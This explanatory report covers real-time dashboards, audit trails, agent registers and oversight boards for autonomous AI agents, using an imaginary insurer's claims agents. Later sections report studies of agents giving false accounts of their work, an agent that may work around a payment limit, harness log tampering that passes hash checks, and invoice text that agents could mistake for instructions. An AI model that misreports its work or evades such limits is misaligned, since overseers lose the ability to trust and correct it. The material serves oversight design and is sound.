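# Real-time auditing dashboards and human-AI oversight boards for autonomous AI agents

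## Why autonomous agents need a different kind of oversight

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Unlike a chatbot's replies, an agent's output can change a file, send an email or move money, and someone has to be accountable for the result.

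Oversight of agents means that people can see what the agents do, judge it and step in. A patient user with one agent can do this by clicking "approve" before each action. Organisations now run too many agents for that, and real-time auditing dashboards and oversight boards are meant to make oversight possible at this scale. A dashboard shows people what agents are doing while there is still time to intervene. A board is a standing body that sets limits for agents, decides hard cases and is accountable for the whole oversight system.

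### One task, many actions

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the loop inside an agent with receipts from a business trip. When a user asks the agent to submit them, it plans the steps (transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, categorise the expense, submit it), carries out the first, looks at the result, adjusts and continues. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it has no information about the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Even without this problem, five receipts at four steps each require twenty actions, all based on a one-sentence instruction.

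An agent makes a tool call each time it uses an outside program. It can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are other agents that often work in parallel. Anthropic acknowledges that subagents make the work harder to follow because it no longer forms a single visible thread.

An imaginary insurer runs 200 AI agents that process claims. A human claims handler gives one agent a claim for a storm-damaged roof and tells it to settle the claim if the policy covers the damage. The agent reads the claim form, fetches the policy and looks up the wind speed on the day of the damage. It has one subagent estimate the repair cost from the photographs and another check the roofer's invoice for signs of fraud. It then calculates the amount due, records its decision in the claims database, orders the payment and emails the policyholder.

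Only those last three steps change anything outside the agent, but the mistake may have happened much earlier. If the agent fetched last year's policy, the payment can be wrong even if every later step is correct. A person who reviews only the payment sees a plausible amount and a matching invoice. The fraud check may have returned only one line, "invoice consistent", while the details stayed in the subagent's session.

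Together, the 200 agents take 100,000 actions in a ten-hour day, which is 500 per agent, or nearly three per second across the company. Fifty of those actions are harmful, such as paying the wrong account, refusing a valid claim, or sending medical details to a stranger. A real insurer would not know how many were harmful, and much of the work of oversight goes into estimating that number.

The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agents to work. The company that built the model or agent is the developer, and the claims handler is the user. The policyholder is none of these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the research on agents, treats such people as a separate group because they bear the consequences without having delegated anything, and so need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy.

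### How far agents act rather than advise

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agents' tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent. Stein collected 177,436 public tools written for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting models to tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of total use rose from 27% to 65%.

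"Use" here means downloads, and Stein could not see whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. The count would also miss private tools, such as those an insurer writes for its own claims system. Most of the action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the rise. These are harder to check than a tool that can only order payments, because a mouse click could carry out almost any action.

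Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 998,481 calls sampled from customers' traffic. A Claude model classified the calls. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. When Anthropic's researchers checked by hand, they found that the model sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement, so they treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. They also could not tell real deployments from tests, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering.

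So agents act often, but mostly in ways people can undo and with some human involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, likewise describes most AI agents as not fully autonomous. But Zhu and Cai found that the spread of interfaces that let agents act is much better documented than the means of checking whether their actions were authorised, correct and recoverable.

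### Three modes of oversight

The usual vocabulary for human oversight comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) defines the vocabulary's three terms.

With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. In practice, the system proposes an action, and nothing happens until someone approves it. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a benefits office where AI drafts a decision on an application and an employee makes the final decision and signs it.

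With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a bank's software blocks a suspicious transaction, and an analyst may later reverse the block. The expert group's definition also includes human intervention during the system's design, but most people now use the phrase to mean monitoring.

A human *in command* is less involved in individual cases. This person or body oversees the system's overall activity, including its legal and social effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

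An organisation can use all three at once. The insurer might require a person to approve any payment above €10,000 and have people watch the rest, while its board bars agents from working on injury claims.

### Why approval cannot cover everything

If the insurer tried to approve every action, reviewing 100,000 actions at one minute each would take about 1,667 hours. That would require 167 people working ten hours without a break to supervise 200 agents. Even at thirty seconds per action, it would take 84 people. With 167 reviewers, each would check 600 actions a day and see a harmful one roughly every three or four days, and people struggle to stay attentive when harmful actions are that rare.

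People would then probably click "approve" without looking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that where approvals are pro forma, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the level stated in the policy. The insurer would be paying 167 salaries for control that exists only on paper. The expert group had already conceded in 2020 that intervening in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

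People who work with agents every day come to rely less on step-by-step approval too. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that requiring a human to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

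Some suspicion is fair, because Anthropic sells the product in question and fewer prompts make it more pleasant to use. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may interrupt more simply because they take on harder tasks. Insurers have a larger reason for doubt. The evidence comes overwhelmingly from programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, and there is no similar test for whether a claim was rightly refused.

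The insurer could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. If its actions resembled Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of them, or 800 a day, would be irreversible. Reviewing each for two minutes would take 27 hours, which three people could manage. Claims work involves many letters and payments, so the true share is probably higher. At 5%, the insurer would need 17 people, which would be expensive but conceivable. It could also ask people to approve a plan for each claim instead of each step, as Claude Code's Plan Mode does for programming tasks. This would require far fewer approvals, but an agent could still fetch the wrong policy while carrying out a sound plan.

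Actions that an agent takes without prior approval need some other safeguard. According to the expert group, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### What "real time" means

Watching only helps if the watcher can still do something. In the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, real-time oversight matters most because it is the window in which a person can review a system's behaviour and intervene before its output takes effect. For agents, a slightly wider definition is more useful: oversight is in real time when it is fast enough to change the outcome. As a rule of thumb,

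time to notice + time to review + time to stop < time until the harm is final.

The time available to stop or undo an agent's action varies enormously. An email is final once it leaves, so any check has to come before the agent sends it, unless the insurer holds outgoing mail in a queue for a few minutes. For a payment, the time depends on the bank. If the insurer sends its payments in one batch at five o'clock, a steward who opens an alert at three has two hours to stop a payment; with instant transfers, the money has already gone. A deleted database is gone at once, but a backup from the night before limits the damage to a day's work. Without a backup, the command has to be blocked before it runs.

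Suppose an automated check flags an agent's action after five seconds, a person decides on it twelve minutes later, and cancelling it takes another minute. That is fast enough to stop a payment waiting to go out in a batch, but not an email that is sent immediately. Whether a dashboard works in real time therefore depends on the action. An organisation has to work out how much time it has to cancel each type of action before it can say how fast its reviewers must be.

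Some harms continue over time, so oversight can still limit them after they begin. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes how an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. An alert after five minutes would not have undone the exposure, but would have shortened it by nearly two hours.

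### Monitoring, auditing and governing

The word "oversight" often covers three activities. Monitoring means watching actions as they happen, so that someone can intervene. Auditing means examining a system or its records against stated requirements, and the expert group's definition also requires the examination to be independent. Governing means deciding what the agents may do and who may change those permissions.

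Double payments can involve monitoring, auditing and governing. A person monitoring the dashboard sees that an agent is about to pay a claim twice and stops it. A month later, an auditor goes through the records and finds thirty double payments that nobody stopped, all from a week when the automated check was using an out-of-date rule. The board then governs by barring agents from paying any claim that already has a payment against it.

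The term "real-time auditing" is imprecise. An employee who watches the company's own agents is monitoring them rather than auditing them, even with a good dashboard. The term makes sense if the dashboard tests actions against written rules as they occur and draws on the same records that an independent auditor will later use. The auditor can then check the people watching the agents as well as the agents themselves.

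### The parts of the structure

For the insurer, the whole arrangement fits on one line:

agent acts → audit trail keeps the record → AI validator checks → human steward decides → oversight board sets the limits for the agent

An assessor from outside the oversight process tests every part of it. Risky actions are checked before they take effect, and all others just after.

| Part | What it receives | What it may decide |
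|---|---|---|
| AI agent | A task, a set of tools and limits on their use | The next step, within those limits |
| Audit trail: an ordered record of what an agent saw, did and had authority to do | An entry for every action, including those of subagents | Nothing; agents cannot alter it |
| AI validator: an automated system that checks another agent's actions against stated rules | The action, its context and the rules | Whether to pass an action, hold it or flag it to a steward; never whether to loosen a rule |
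| Human steward: a named person with the duty, information and authority to review and stop agents | Flagged actions, a sample of unflagged ones and the evidence behind both | Whether to approve, reject or reverse an action, stop an agent or refer a case to the board |
| Oversight board | Referred cases, incident reports, error rates and the assessor's findings | What agents may do, which actions need approval and whether a type of agent runs at all |
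| Outside assessor | Access to records, systems and staff | What to test and what to report; never how to run the agents |

An oversight board can do little more than watch if it lacks the authority to alter or halt a system. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS recounts that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

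This full combination is a design proposal, but its parts exist separately. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, already uses a classifier to allow or block some of the agent's actions. It handles many others with fixed lists of permitted commands and with sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where a mistake does little damage. Claude Code's users approve plans and interrupt work, much as a steward would. The expert group's 2020 glossary has an entry for an AI ethics review board, with authority and access to information in proportion to its task. Combining these parts to oversee 100,000 actions a day is harder. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen judged that there was not yet any mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity of current deployments.

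## Assigning responsibility before an agent starts work

The insurer has to assign responsibility for its agents before they start work, because after a mistake everyone involved has a reason to say the duty was someone else's.

Suppose a policyholder claims €8,000 for a storm-damaged roof. The agent opens last year's version of her policy, which excludes storm damage to roofs more than twenty years old. This year's policy has no such exclusion. The agent drafts a refusal, which goes to a steward because the insurer's rules require a person to approve refusals. His screen shows the exclusion and the age of the roof, but not the date of the policy. He approves the letter after forty seconds, so the insurer refuses a valid claim.

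### How responsibility gets lost

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. Holding someone responsible normally requires that the person knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer determines how it behaves, and an operator who follows the manual knows what to expect. Neither can fully predict a machine that learns from experience. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

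He was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. The insurer's model may not, but its behaviour still varies with the documents it reads and changes with each new version. Nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to open expired policies, and nobody could have predicted that it would open one for this policyholder. But the claims manager could have predicted that an agent would sometimes open the wrong document, and could have measured how often before letting it refuse claims. So the responsibility gap applies more to this particular mistake than to the decision to let agents refuse claims without a check on the policy's date. The gap would be much wider if the agent had failed in a way nobody had seen before.

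In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result. The refused claim presents the same problem. The developer trained a model that tends to trust the first search result. The vendor, which built the agent around that model and sold it, supplied a search tool that ignores dates. The insurer's IT staff kept expired policies in the same folder as current ones, the claims manager let agents draft refusals, and the steward approved the letter. Each can truthfully say that better work by someone else would have prevented the mistake.

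Thompson judged each official by whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or done little, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because then no individual is held responsible. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out, such as the claims manager, whose job included finding out where the agents got their policies. The IT staff have a decent excuse if nobody told them that agents would search the folder.

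In practice, the blame may well go to the steward. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even after having had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on the control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

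The steward was in a similar position. His name is on the refusal, but he lacked the one fact that would have revealed the mistake. Even if the insurer disciplined and retrained him, another steward could still approve a refusal based on an expired policy.

### How people can stay responsible

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, responds to the worry about responsibility gaps. Much of the debate was about autonomous weapons, but their account applies to other systems too. They argue that people can control a system without directing its every move, provided the system meets two conditions.

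One condition, which they called *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The other, *tracing*, requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The roof claim fails on tracking because the insurer examines claims to pay what the current policy covers, and the agent's decision depended on an expired one. The insurer could have tested for this before launch by changing a clause in the current policy for each of fifty old claims and checking whether the agent's decisions changed too. If the agent was reading expired policies, its decisions would stay the same.

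The refusal meets the tracing condition only if the claims manager understood the risk when she approved the agent. She would have understood it if she had seen tests in which the agent opened the wrong policy in 2% of claims, and had accepted that rate. If she had only watched the vendor's demonstration, she would have signed the approval without understanding the risk. The steward does not meet the condition in either case, because nobody had told him that the agent could open an expired policy.

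This is more useful for preparing a system than for finding someone to blame later. It also leaves hard questions open. For example, the insurer has to decide how much understanding is enough when nobody fully understands how a large language model reaches its outputs. A reasonable minimum would be for a claims manager to know how often the agent makes mistakes, what kinds it makes and which checks catch them.

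It also matters whose reasons the system tracks. An agent that refused every doubtful claim could serve the insurer's commercial interests while treating policyholders unfairly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track *moral* reasons, which rules out such an agent in principle. But someone at the insurer still has to turn those reasons into instructions, and policyholders have no say in how that is done.

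### Matching duties to knowledge and power

A working rule follows from these arguments. Each duty should go to someone who can both find out about a problem and act on it. When one person has the knowledge and another has the power, the insurer has to give one of them both. For example, it could show stewards the policy date or let the person who maintains the policy folder block letters. If it cannot give anyone both, agents should not do that task.

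The rule works less well when knowledge and power belong to different companies. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms. Among 105 firms that answered the full survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those the firms considered highly material. For these highly material outside systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. The firms could switch such systems off, but much of what they knew about them came from the vendors. The figures describe only the firms that took part.

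If read carelessly, the rule also rewards ignorance, since a manager who never asks for the error rate could claim to be responsible for nothing. Thompson's treatment of ignorance fixes this by making it part of the manager's duty to find out. For example, the claims manager's job description might require her to check fifty refusals against current policies each month.

Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the error. The policyholder is still owed €8,000, and the insurer should pay because it chose to use agents and benefits from them. Whether the insurer can then recover the money from the vendor depends on liability law.

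### The agent register

None of this works if the insurer does not know which agents it has. An agent register lists every agent in use, along with each agent's limits and the people responsible for it.

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, contains examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing programmes. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), counts 20 short case studies and notes that the FCA created no new requirements. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of AI agents so that they can monitor and manage them.

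The FCA's examples of poor practice show why the register should come first. According to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment.

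The FCA prescribes no single model of governance, so the entry below is a proposal. It is for the agents that handle roof claims.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle storm claims for roofs, up to €10,000 each; no injury claims |
| Owner | The claims manager, by name, with a named deputy and a named senior executive above them |
| Permissions | Read claims and policies, record decisions, draft letters, order payments up to €10,000 in total per claim |
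| Data | Current policies, claim forms, photographs, invoices and weather records; no medical records |
| Model version | Exact versions of the model, instructions and tools, with the date of the last test |
| Delegated subagents | A repair-cost estimator and an invoice checker; both can only read, and neither can create further subagents |
| Who may stop it | Any steward on duty, the owner, the deputy or the head of IT security; only the owner or deputy may restart it |

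Agents with the same model, instructions and permissions can share one such entry, as long as each has its own identifier, so the insurer does not need to write 200.

An agent's purpose should be narrow enough for people to notice when the agent goes beyond it. A purpose such as "handle claims" could cover almost anything from paying an invoice to investigating a policyholder for fraud.

The **owner** has to be a person, because a department cannot explain a decision at a hearing. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the FCA will expect a firm to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. These may be different people, so the entry has room for both. If the owner leaves, the deputy should take over that day, and if there is no deputy, the agents should stop.

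*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get authority to act. It distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. The payment system may correctly recognise an agent's login, but the agent may still lack authority to pay this claim. Surapani and colleagues therefore want software to check authority at every tool call, rather than give an agent broad access at the start. The register would supply the limits for those checks.

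An agent's limits should also depend on the authority of the person using it. Suppose a junior claims handler may approve payments of up to €2,000 but gives a claim to an agent that may pay up to €10,000. The handler could then use the agent to make payments he has no authority to approve. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the payment system should apply the lower of the two limits.

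A limit on each payment is also insufficient, because an agent could pay €9,000 twice on the same claim. The entry therefore sets a total for each claim. Surapani and colleagues identify "aggregation bounds", limits on what separate actions add up to, as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. A total per claim is easy to enforce, but it is harder to notice when fifty permitted requests for data have together revealed someone's medical history.

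An accurate **data** field could have prevented the wrongful refusal, but only if the software had enforced it. An agent can still open old policies when the register lists "current policies", unless its access to the old folder is removed. The entry should also mark which sources strangers can write to. A roofer's invoice may contain text that an agent mistakes for an instruction, so the agent may use the invoice as evidence but should never follow instructions in it.

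A new **model version** can behave differently even if nothing else changes. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the claims manager will have tested an agent that the insurer no longer runs. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA found that firms that safely use AI manage their suppliers so that they can anticipate and plan for model updates. The insurer's contract should require the vendor to give notice of a model change, and the insurer should repeat its tests before accepting the new version.

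**Delegated subagents** may exist for only a few seconds, so nobody can register each one in advance, but the insurer can register the permitted kinds. Surapani and colleagues warn that subagents may have their own hidden instructions, memories and login details, which can let their authority drift. In a well-designed system, authority can only stay the same or shrink as one agent passes work to another. The invoice checker should not be able to order a payment merely because the agent that created it can.

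Finally, the register names the people who may stop the agent. A steward should not need a manager's permission, since the manager may be in a meeting while the agent sends letters, but restarting the agent can wait until the manager is available.

The register will be incomplete if it depends on people remembering to fill it in. The insurer can refuse a login to any agent without an entry, but this doesn't cover agents that arrive inside other products, such as an email program that gains one in an update. The FCA's publication covers AI embedded in another system as well as tools that staff use to support decisions. Mondaq also advises firms to map the AI their service providers depend on. For the insurer, that could include an agent that a surveyor uses to write damage reports.

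Many firms would need a less demanding entry than this one. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of the 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to The Legal 500.

### Dividing duties among companies

The register covers the insurer's own staff, but the vendor and the developer also have duties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses this wider group. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability and human oversight. It spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platform providers and the open source community, and concludes that no single actor can make agents reliable,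 secure and trustworthy.

Responsibility for an agent is shared, but this is also the problem of many hands on a larger scale. The responsibility has to be divided into separate duties, each assigned to a named person.

Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that divides a task among agents and passes their results around, can see each handoff to a subagent, which the model developer and the insurer may not. Surapani and colleagues give operational responsibility to the deployer, because the deployer chooses the model and tools, sets the policies and issues the login details. If the vendor runs the orchestration layer as a service, though, the insurer cannot record the handoffs without the vendor's help, so the contract has to require the vendor to supply those records. If the insurer ran the layer on its own computers, it would have to keep the records itself.

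The insurer could divide the duties like this:

| Party | What it can know and change | Duty to keep records | Duty of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and known weaknesses | Supply test results and a history of versions | Disclose serious faults and correct them |
| Agent vendor, running the orchestration layer | How the agent searches, uses tools and divides work | Record every tool call and handoff, and give the insurer access | Correct faults in the agent and provide a stop control that works |
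| Insurer, through a named senior executive | Which work agents do and how many people oversee them | Keep the register and the complete audit trail | Put mistakes right for policyholders and pay for enough stewards |
| Claims manager | The agents' error rates and permissions | Keep test results and reasons for approving or changing an agent | Test agents before launch, then restrict or withdraw them if necessary |
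| Steward | The cases and evidence on the screen | Record each decision and the reason for it | Reject, stop or refer doubtful actions |
| Oversight board | Incidents and error rates across all agents | Record its decisions and any dissent | Set limits and decide whether a type of agent runs at all |

Under this division, the insurer pays the claim and apologises. The vendor is responsible for the search tool that ignored dates, and the claims manager is responsible for approving the agent without testing which policies it opened. If the board was told about earlier incidents and left the agents' powers unchanged, it has to explain why. The developer also has to explain itself if it knew that the model relied too readily on the first search result but told nobody.

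The steward is responsible only for what he did with the evidence in front of him. If the screen had shown the policy's date and he had ignored it, he would bear more responsibility, though less if he had 600 cases to review that day.

The insurer cannot assign the responsibilities in its own row to the vendor. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that, in the FCA's view, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm builds an AI system or buys it. The UK's competition regulator similarly holds that a business remains responsible for what its customer-facing agent does, even if an outside supplier provides the agent.

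A senior executive can be named as responsible for agents she is unable to oversee. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA does not expect senior managers to be technical specialists, but does expect them to understand the risks well enough to exercise effective oversight. An executive who accepts responsibility for 200 agents without seeing their error rates or being able to halt them would take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

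### Why an agent or validator cannot be answerable

The table has no row for the agent that made the mistake. Accountability means explaining what happened and bearing the consequences. An agent can produce an explanation, but it may not accurately describe why the agent acted. The agent cannot bear the consequences in any way that helps the policyholder, because it has no money to pay her and no job or professional licence to lose. The insurer can switch it off, but 199 other agents may keep making the same mistake.

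In a November 2026 speech summarised by The Legal 500, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that people have long delegated work and long faced the risk that whoever does it will not serve their interests. Employers have long been able to deal with this risk by questioning or dismissing employees, who know this can happen to them. An agent's behaviour may change after someone rewrites its instructions, but then the person is responding to the mistake, not the agent.

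Unlike an AI agent, a company owns assets that a court can reach and has directors whom a court can question, so people can hold it responsible even though it is not a human being. The insurer could set aside a fund in an agent's name, but the money would still come from the insurer. If the fund were the only source of compensation, it would mainly protect the insurer from larger claims.

The FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer warns that attributing agency to AI systems risks removing accountability from firms, according to GRIP's *FCA chief sees governance as key to effective embrace of AI*, a report from a London conference. In an October 2026 joint statement on personal agents, which act for individual users, the FCA and three other UK regulators likewise said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation deploying it.

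The same reasoning applies to an AI validator. Suppose one had passed the refusal because the letter quoted the exclusion correctly. That would help explain how the mistake got through, but the insurer would still need to find out who wrote a rule that did not require a current policy. The validator therefore needs its own entry and owner in the register. The claims manager should not be that owner, because the same person would then be responsible both for settling claims quickly and for the check that slows them down.

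## Recording what agents do

When the policyholder with the storm-damaged roof complains, the insurer needs the audit trail to find out which policy the agent opened, what the steward saw and who had let agents draft refusals. The insurer has to decide what the trail will record before the agents start, because nobody can reliably add a missing detail months later.

### What one entry should contain

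Suppose an agent handles a claim for another damaged roof. A subagent estimates the repair at €4,600, but the agent swaps two digits and pays €6,400. A useful entry for that payment has eight fields:

| Field | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:42:07, with a sequence number in case two computers' clocks disagree |
| Agent and version | Claims agent 17, with the exact versions of its model, instructions and tools |
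| Human authoriser | The claims handler who assigned the claim, by name |
| Parent task | Entry 1, in which the handler assigned the claim |
| Input | This year's insurance policy (entry 2) and the repair estimate (entry 4) |
| Tool call and parameters | Payment order: €6,400 to the account ending in 381 |
| Policy result | Allowed under version 12 of the insurer's payment rules |
| Outcome | The bank accepted the order, with its reference number |

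*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether an agent followed the rule. Suppose the insurer forbids payments above the repair estimate, but its log records only "payment ordered", without the amount. More entries like this would not show whether the agent complied. The right verdict would be "undecidable", which a manager could easily misread as "no violations found".

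Logs should include failed attempts as well as successful actions. Suppose an agent tries to pay €12,000, is blocked by a €10,000 limit, and then pays €9,900. If the log contains only the successful payment, a reviewer will see an ordinary transaction and miss that the agent may have been trying to get around the limit.

### Following a payment back to a person

The claim with the swapped digits produces five entries:

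| Entry | Parent | Who acted | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Claims handler | Assigns the claim to agent 17 | Agent starts |
| 2 | 1 | Agent 17 | Opens this year's policy | Policy covers storm damage |
| 3 | 1 | Agent 17 | Asks a subagent for a repair estimate | Subagent starts |
| 4 | 3 | Estimating subagent | Examines six photographs | Estimate of €4,600 |
| 5 | 1 | Agent 17 | Orders a payment of €6,400 | Bank accepts the order |

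An investigator starts with the payment in entry 5. Its parent is entry 1, which leads to the claims handler. The payment's input field points to the estimate in entry 4, which traces back through its parent, entry 3, to entry 1. From these links, the investigator knows that the subagent worked for agent 17 on this claim and that the amount changed between the estimate and the payment.

The parent identifiers alone would not have revealed the mistake, because they show who asked for an action but not which information it relied on. The investigator could not rely on the times either, because with 200 agents taking nearly three actions per second, entries from many different claims sit next to each other in the log.

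Without parent identifiers, it might be impossible to trace the subagent's work to a person. The subagent may have a valid login and pass every security check without being linked to a task that a person authorised. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. If a subagent runs on the vendor's computers, the insurer's agent has to pass the parent identifier along with the task, and the vendor has to keep it.

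### How a hash chain reveals changes

After the overpayment, an employee could change the estimate in entry 4 of the log from €4,600 to €6,400 to make the payment look correct. A hash chain makes such a change visible.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the one before:

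h_i = H(h_(i-1) + record_i)

Here H is the hash function, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, and the plus sign joins the two pieces of text. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy covers storm damage | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Estimate of €4,600, changed to €6,400 | b90a | e843 |
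| 3 | Payment of €6,400 | 2f55 | 91d6 |

A checker recalculates each hash from the start. The first matches, but the second comes out as e843 and the log contains b90a, so something has changed. If the employee also replaces b90a with e843, the third hash no longer matches, because 2f55 was calculated using b90a. Changing one record therefore invalidates every later hash.

An employee with full control of the log can get around this by recalculating all the later hashes. The new chain ends in 91d6 and is consistent. Only someone who knows that the original ended in 2f55 can detect the forgery, so the insurer has to give the latest hash to someone its staff cannot influence. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log run by the operator still requires others to trust the operator. In a dispute over an unpaid claim, the insurer has a motive to change the log.

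The outsider should also keep a record of the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that if someone cuts off the end of a valid chain, the rest is still a valid chain. Without the count or the latest hash, a checker can't tell the shortened log from one that was always that length.

The hash reveals nothing about the claim to its recipient, which could be an outside auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. If the insurer lodges a hash every 1,000 entries, or about every six minutes, an intruder can rewrite only the last few minutes of the log without detection, compared with up to a day if the insurer lodges one each evening. Recovering the €4,600 estimate also requires a copy of the log stored elsewhere, because the hash does not contain the original text.

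### An unaltered log can still be wrong

A trustworthy record needs four properties. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed the record since it was written, and *completeness* means that no relevant action is missing. *Truthfulness* means that the entries match what happened, and *intelligibility* means that a person can find and understand the relevant entries. A hash chain secures only integrity. If the agent's software writes "€4,600 paid" when €6,400 left the account, the chain preserves the false entry.

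In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tampered with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Gaps in logs also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model were missing tool calls, although each log looked complete. Dai and colleagues also had language models examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the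 framework.

Careful reading of an agent's log can't replace a separate record of what the agent did. When 115 logs each contained one altered passage, human readers noticed only 37% of the alterations by majority vote. The best-performing language model at spotting alterations flagged 85% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the original logs. The tests used short programming tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to insurance claims. But in both settings, a reader with only one account has nothing to compare it with.

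### Why the agent should not write its own record

An agent's summary of its work is even weaker evidence than its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and final report, which the agent writes, from the log of tool calls that ran. The report can be false. In one trial in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), an agent claimed that a suspicious file had never run, but independent logs showed 19 executions.

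Other studies have also found agents misreporting their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where agents departed from what developers wanted. That figure is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that assured its user a change had solved a database problem, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

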